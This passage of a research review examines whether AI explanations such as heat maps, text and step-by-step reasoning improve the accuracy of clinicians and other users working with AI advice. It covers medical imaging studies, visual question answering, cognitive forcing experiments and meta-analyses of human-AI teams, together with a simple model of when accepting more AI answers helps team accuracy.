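Adding the heat map to the text removed much of the over-reliance and took almost no extra time. Participants spent 43.1 seconds per case with both, 42.8 with the text alone, 39.6 with the heat map alone and 36.0 with neither.

The combination helped most when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, meaning that right advice came with a more correct explanation or wrong advice with a less correct one. The reported differences imply these accuracies for matching cases:

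| No explanation | Heat map | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.3% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 83.6% |

The advantage of combining text and map remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The combination probably helps because the text describes what to look for and the map shows where. If the text describes fluid at the base of the lung but the map highlights the top, the doctor has a reason to doubt the advice. In the 2020 study by Alipour and colleagues, the group that received every explanation had no such advantage, but it had to deal with several displays at once.

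When the explanation and the advice did not match, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and 3.9 with both (*p* = 0.06 for the latter). These losses explain how the combination could do so well in matching cases without significantly raising accuracy overall. A hospital could not show explanations only in matching cases, because it would first have to know whether the advice was right. It could try to make explanations match more often, for example by training the system to write weaker explanations for findings it is likely to get wrong.

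Heat maps alone don't reliably protect clinicians from biased AI advice, either. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study in which 457 hospital clinicians judged X-rays with AI advice, half of them with heat maps. As the title indicates, a biased system could still mislead those who saw the maps.

### What participants preferred

After the test, participants ranked text first, with an average rank of 1.85 (where 1 is best), followed by the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps (3.11). They also rated text best on all five qualities in the survey, including trust and transparency. They estimated that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both were right equally often.

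A developer who followed these rankings would keep the text and drop the heat maps, which would make users more likely to accept wrong advice. The combination of the two ranked close behind text alone on average, and slightly more participants ranked it first (40.0% compared with 38.9%), so a hospital could choose this safer option without displeasing many doctors.

Ratings of individual explanations were less misleading. Participants rated explanations as more useful in cases they judged correctly, and this link was about equally strong for every type of explanation. But they also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI. Similarly, users of the 2020 system seem to have liked explanations that led them to expect a right answer.

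### Doctors with more experience

Xu and colleagues also showed 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin diseases and asked them for a diagnosis in their own words. Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it, and the researchers conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them.

The test was too hard to show this convincingly. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who replaces one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but their score stays at zero. Medical students relied on the AI more than physicians in the same task. However, the researchers classed people as deferential if they got cases right only when the AI was right. Someone who ignores the AI can fit that pattern too, if they don't know enough to solve the other cases. When physicians saw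 the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, the share classed as deferential rose most with text, by 19 points. Experience may therefore protect physicians less when they have not yet formed an opinion.

Written explanations seemed to help specialists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and CT or MRI images. One group worked alone, and the others received one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than the group with the brief diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

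Spitzer and colleagues attribute this to radiologists using the reasoning to catch errors, but their data support this claim only when the step-by-step advice is compared with the list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time, the brief advice 30.6% and the first item on the list 80.0%. The reasoning therefore did not help them reject more wrong diagnoses than the brief advice did.

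Part of the gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it answered briefly. The step-by-step group still did better when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice and explanation were correct. But the advantage was not significant in cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so there was no complementary performance. In the step-by-step group, radiologists followed right advice at least 90.8% of the time, which by itself gives 0.8 × 90.8% ≈ 72.6% right diagnoses. Since they stayed below GPT-4's 80%, they can have found the right diagnosis in at most

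$$\frac{0.80 - 0.726}{0.20} \approx 37\%$$

of the cases where GPT-4 was wrong, although they rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses. For Kayser and colleagues' participants, rejecting a false alarm was enough to be right. Someone who rejects a wrong diagnosis in an open question still has to find the right one, and may need a different kind of help for that.

### Doctors who ask their own questions

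The radiologists could not question GPT-4, because the researchers had written the prompts and collected the answers beforehand. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the joint accuracy of clinicians and a medical VLM when the clinicians ask their own questions about an image. Suitable systems exist, such as *RadVLM* (Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues, 2025), a model that can hold a conversation about a chest X-ray.

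In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), two radiologists read ten X-rays alone, then with the AI's list of abnormalities, then with its full reasoning. The researchers recorded reading times and ratings, but two readers and ten cases are far too few to measure accuracy. A larger trial tested EyeFM, a VLM for eye care. According to a summary by jameslk, *AI Foundation Model Improves Ophthalmologist Diagnostic Accuracy in Randomized Controlled Trial*, the trial involved 16 ophthalmologists and 668 patients, and the rate of correct diagnoses was 92.2% with the model and 75.4% without it. This is a large gain for real teams, but the trial measured the combined effect of all the model's help, so it can't show how much asking questions contributed.

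Most tests of medical VQA score doctors and models separately. On 200 X-ray cases in *ReXVQA* (2025), the model MedGemma answered 83.84% correctly and the best of three radiologists 77.27%. But in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three board-certified radiologists were more accurate than every system on a balanced set of questions. Neither result predicts how well a doctor and a model would do together. If the best radiologist in *ReXVQA* had always known when to believe MedGemma, the pair would have scored between 84% and 100%, depending on how many of the cases MedGemma missed the radiologist also missed.

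## Why explanations help in some teams and not in others

In a study by Kayser and colleagues, text explanations made junior doctors more willing to agree with the AI. Whether greater agreement helps a team depends on both how often the AI is right and what people can do after they reject an answer.

### When accepting more answers pays off

Suppose a system's answer is right with probability *p*. The person accepts it with probability *a* when it is right and *b* when it is wrong. If they reject it, they look for an answer themselves, and they find the right one with probability *h* when the system was right and *k* when it was wrong. *h* and *k* can differ because questions the system gets wrong are often hard for people too.

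When the system is right, the team succeeds if the person accepts the answer, or rejects it and then finds it anyway. When the system is wrong, the team succeeds only if the person rejects the answer and finds the right one. Team accuracy is therefore

$$T = p\,[a + (1-a)h] + (1-p)(1-b)k$$

Now suppose an explanation raises *a* by *A* and *b* by *B*. Accepting another right answer helps only if the person would otherwise have missed it, and accepting another wrong one hurts only if they would otherwise have corrected it. The explanation improves the team's accuracy only if

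$$pA(1-h) > (1-p)Bk$$

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time and the person working with it has *h* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.5. Without explanations, the person accepts 85% of the system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and the team's accuracy is 0.824. With explanations, the person accepts 92% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls to 0.821 because the team gains 1.7 points on questions the system gets right but loses 2 points on those it gets wrong.

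If the system were right 90% of the time, the same explanation would raise the team's accuracy from 89.0% to 89.8%. An experimenter could report this as a success, although the system would have been more accurate alone.

In a yes/no task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is automatically right, so *k* is 1 and *h* is 0. For someone who cannot see the image and has no other source of information, *k* is close to 0. Catching errors then does nothing for the team's accuracy, although it could still stop the person from taking the wrong dose of a medicine. The formula leaves out this benefit because it counts having no answer as equally bad as having a wrong one.

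How often people accept an AI's answers reveals little about the team's accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time. The team's accuracy could then be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which answers people reject. Acceptance also differs from reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if a person's first decision already matches the AI's advice, their final decision can't show whether they relied on it.

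### What follow-up questions change

If people can ask further questions, they can still get help from the system after rejecting an answer. Let *r* be the probability that follow-up questions lead them to a right answer they would otherwise have missed. Then *h* rises to *h* + (1 − *h*)*r*, and *k* to *k* + (1 − *k*)*r*. If *r* is 0.4 in the example with the 80% system, *h* becomes 0.82 and *k* becomes 0.70.

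With follow-up questions, the team scores 0.862 without explanations and 0.844 with them. Explanations lower the score by 1.8 points, compared with 0.3 without follow-up questions, because people who accept a wrong answer stop asking. For the same reason, an explanation that exposes errors becomes more valuable. If it lowered the acceptance of wrong answers from 40% to 20% and changed nothing else, the team would gain 2.8 points with follow-up questions and 2 points without them. A person who starts with a *k* of 0 needs follow-up questions to benefit from noticing an error.

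The value of *r* depends on the error. It is near zero for a misreading such as "grito", which several models repeat every time, and higher for an error that a better photograph would fix.

Letting people question a system about its explanations does not guarantee that they will notice more errors. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that discusses explanations with the user. Explanation interfaces were associated with more over-reliance, and users' greater trust and sense of understanding partly explained this.

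### Matching the AI to the person

Much of the early evidence that explanations help came from tasks at which the AI was far better than people. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0% and the team 74.6%. With two possible answers and an AI this accurate, an explanation could raise the acceptance rate for wrong advice more than six times as much as the rate for right advice and still improve the team's accuracy.

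Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each had room to correct the other and blindly following the AI was not the best strategy. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, while people in pilot tests were right on 87% for beer and 85% for books. On the LSAT questions, the AI was right 65% of the time and people 67%.

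Every team saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which were highlighted passages for the reviews and short written arguments for the LSAT questions. All the teams achieved complementary performance, but no type of explanation improved results significantly over showing the confidence alone. On the beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%, teams with confidence 89%, and teams that also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer 88%. This comparison, with about 100 people per group, is far more precise than the Vicki experiments. Its margin of error is about 1.5 points, so a benefit of even one point is unlikely.

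For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the top answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. For book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes about books and so learned to distrust it. But the AI gave wrong advice on only eight of the 50 reviews in each set and seven of the 20 LSAT questions. Everyone judged the same items, so a few unusual ones could have produced either pattern.

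Some participants saw better explanations, which were passages chosen by a person, with evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. On the beer reviews, 70% of this group found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the group with explanations was not significantly more accurate.

### When a team beats its better member

Bansal and colleagues' teams were unusual in that they did better than either the person or the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. On average, teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners alone (*g* = −0.23,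 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended strongly on which partner was better. Teams beat both partners when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One group of experiments in the analysis used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
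| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. A simpler reason follows from the formula. Skilled people have a higher *k*, so they gain more from each error they catch. Explanations made no significant difference in the analysis. However, it compared experiments that also differed in their tasks and systems, so it is weaker evidence about explanations than a study that randomly assigns them.

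Newer results are similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and used AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, teams again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that could be compared with the AI alone, teams again did worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

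This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (*p* = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they examined. Even if the association is real, explanations may not have helped people judge the AI. In the example with a 90% system, an explanation raised team accuracy only by making people accept more answers.

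The 2024 analysis also left out tasks that either the person or the AI could not do alone, so its results apply less to a blind person asking about a photograph than to a doctor who can read the X-ray. It found that teams did better when they divided the work. This may also hold for VQA, which divides the work by letting the person choose the questions.

### Making answers cheaper to check

One account of the mixed results is that explanations help when they make it easier to check an answer. Checking takes effort, and it pays off only when the answer turns out to be wrong. If a right answer is worth *V* and a check exposes every error, the check is worth its cost *c* only if

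$$(1-p)\,k\,V > c$$

With *p* = 0.8, *k* = 0.5 and a reward of 50 cents, a check is worth 5 cents. If the system is right 95% of the time, a check is worth just over 1 cent. People may therefore have good reason to check less as systems improve, like the participant in the diary study who gradually stopped checking the assistant.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to choose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a line showing the AI's route, which passed through a wall when the AI was wrong.

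In the first experiment, with 340 people, the line reduced over-reliance in large mazes but not in small or medium ones. Solving a small maze is about as easy as checking the line, so the explanation saves little work. The second experiment replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right", which take longer to follow. People accepted more wrong answers than with the line, and about as many as with no explanation. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

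Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, apply the same idea to earlier studies. They argue that explanations can produce complementary performance, with the team doing better than either partner alone, only if they help people verify the answer. Whether the explanation is faithful matters less, they argue. In 24 of the 29 results they list, the explanations did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of these, the team did not do better than both partners, and in the other three it did so even without explanations. In all five results where people could verify the answer, the team did better than both partners.

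Five is a small number, and one is doubtful. Fok and Weld count Feng and Boyd-Graber's quiz game as a success, but an earlier paper by Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, listed it as a failure because the computer outperformed even top players. After the results had been published, Fok and Weld also decided themselves which explanations allowed verification.

The maze experiments randomly assigned explanations and so provide stronger evidence, but they made checking unusually reliable because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake in the explanation. When the question is about an image, every detail in the explanation can be true and the answer can still be wrong. The prediction that explanations would help in medium mazes also failed, and Vasconcelos and colleagues explained afterwards that these mazes were probably not hard enough. Since any failure could be explained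 this way, their account needs an independent measure of effort. Their fifth experiment partly provided one by measuring how much money an explanation was worth to people, and found that it was worth more in harder mazes.

People may also fail to use an available check. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking answers about food science, cites a study in which even experts trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with a helpful-looking diagram.

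Accepting a wrong answer can still be reasonable. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, accepting the AI's answer is sensible even if it later proves wrong. They recommend judging a person's reliance on the AI by what that person could have expected at the time, and the team by its overall performance.

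### Adding new information

An explanation can also help by telling people something they did not know, which can raise *h* and *k* so that they find more right answers themselves. Suppose an explanation in the original example without follow-up questions raises *h* from 0.7 to 0.8 and *k* from 0.5 to 0.7 but leaves acceptance unchanged. Team accuracy rises from 0.824 to 0.860, although people are no better at telling when the system is wrong.

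New information can also help people judge a model's answer, since a model that only elaborates on its answer gives them little they can use to test it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a model's justifications help users tell right answers from wrong ones, and reports that improving on this measure required outside information suited to the subject.

The amount of information in an explanation is a poor guide to how much the explanation helps. LLaVA's explanations gave participants many details of a hidden picture but hardly changed their accuracy.

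As in ExAG, it can also be hard to tell whether an explanation explains the answer or just gives people more information. Researchers can at least separate the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment that did this by revealing the AI's prediction and its explanation in separate stages. It also concludes that different tasks call for different kinds of support.

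### Thinking before seeing the answer

Even a useful explanation doesn't help people who don't think about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes remedies that help users understand the AI from those that get them to consider the evidence for themselves. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three remedies of the second kind, known as cognitive forcing functions. Participants either decided before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their decision, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

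The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly 75% of the time. The table shows how often participants identified it correctly.

| | AI wrong | All meals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| AI with explanation | 8% | 56% |
| AI with explanation and forcing | 27% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the success rate when the AI was wrong, but it did not significantly improve the overall result. Judging by the averages, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. This cancelled most of the gain, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. The AI alone would still have been more accurate than every group, and when it was wrong, people who used it still did worse than people without it.

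According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, other studies also found that such measures reduce over-reliance without making people better at knowing when to rely on the AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that measures that are too disruptive can also increase mental effort and reduce performance or trust. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

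Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, both people who enjoy demanding thinking and those who enjoy it less became better at finding the ingredient to remove. Only the first group became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing a suitable replacement.

### Comparing the VQA studies

The studies of VQA teams differ in what people could see and do, as well as in the explanations they received.

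| Study | Who saw the image | Follow-up questions | Explanation | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuessWhich, 2017 | System; player saw candidates | Yes | None | Rank of the secret photograph | No significant difference between two versions of the system |
| Vicki, 2017 and 2018 | Both | No | Score bars and heat maps | Predicting success and answers | No measurable benefit |
| ExAG, 2019 | System; player saw candidates | Yes | Attention maps and related questions | Games won | About 5 points more, but uncertain |
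| Five explanation conditions, 2020 | Both | No, but one group could redraw the map | Maps, scene graph and text | Predicting success | Better at expecting errors |
| Ranking of skills, 2020 | Both | No | Attention maps | Ranking four kinds of question | Better with one system, unclear with the other |
| Error maps, 2021 | Both | No | Attention and error maps | Predicting success | About 3 points better |
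| Grayscale images, 2024 | Both, but the system sometimes without colour | No | Text | Ratings of competence | Higher ratings after wrong answers |
| Chest X-rays, 2024 | Both | No | Heat map, text or both | Judging a suggested finding | No overall gain; text alone increased agreement |
| Hidden images, 2025 | System | No | Text with quality scores | Judging answers | 11 points better with the best score on one dataset |
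| Visual assistant in daily use, 2026 | System; some users had low vision | Yes | No separate explanation | Correctness of answers | 26% of the answers received were false |

In the experiments on predicting success, people could not check the system's answer because they did not see it beforehand. Explanations could help only by giving them information about the answer or about likely errors. This fits the results reasonably well, since the error maps and some of the 2020 explanations contained such information and Vicki's score bars contained almost none. But it doesn't easily explain why attention maps seemed to help in 2020 and not with Vicki.

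The effort of checking an answer is a better explanation for the results with grayscale images and X-rays. People could easily see when an answer about an everyday photograph was wrong, so the text explanations saved them little work, just as the line did in a small maze. X-rays are harder for junior doctors to judge, and text alone probably did little to make checking easier. Adding a heat map to the text may have made it easier, but this does not explain why heat maps alone had so little effect.

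ExAG fits both accounts, because its related answers gave players new information and made checking easier. Follow-up questions probably increased the benefit, because a player who doubted an answer could ask again before guessing.

The quality scores gave new information to participants who could not see the image, because the scores were computed using a model that had access to it. The random numbers worked more like cognitive forcing because they made people hesitate, although nobody had to decide before seeing the AI's answer.

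None of these VQA experiments compared people who answered before seeing the system's answer with people who answered afterwards. The closest evidence comes from a study by Xu and colleagues, in which physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its diagnosis before making their own. Answering first would do little for a blind person who has only the assistant's description to rely on. They would benefit more from an easy way to check it, such as advice on retaking the photograph before they ask again.
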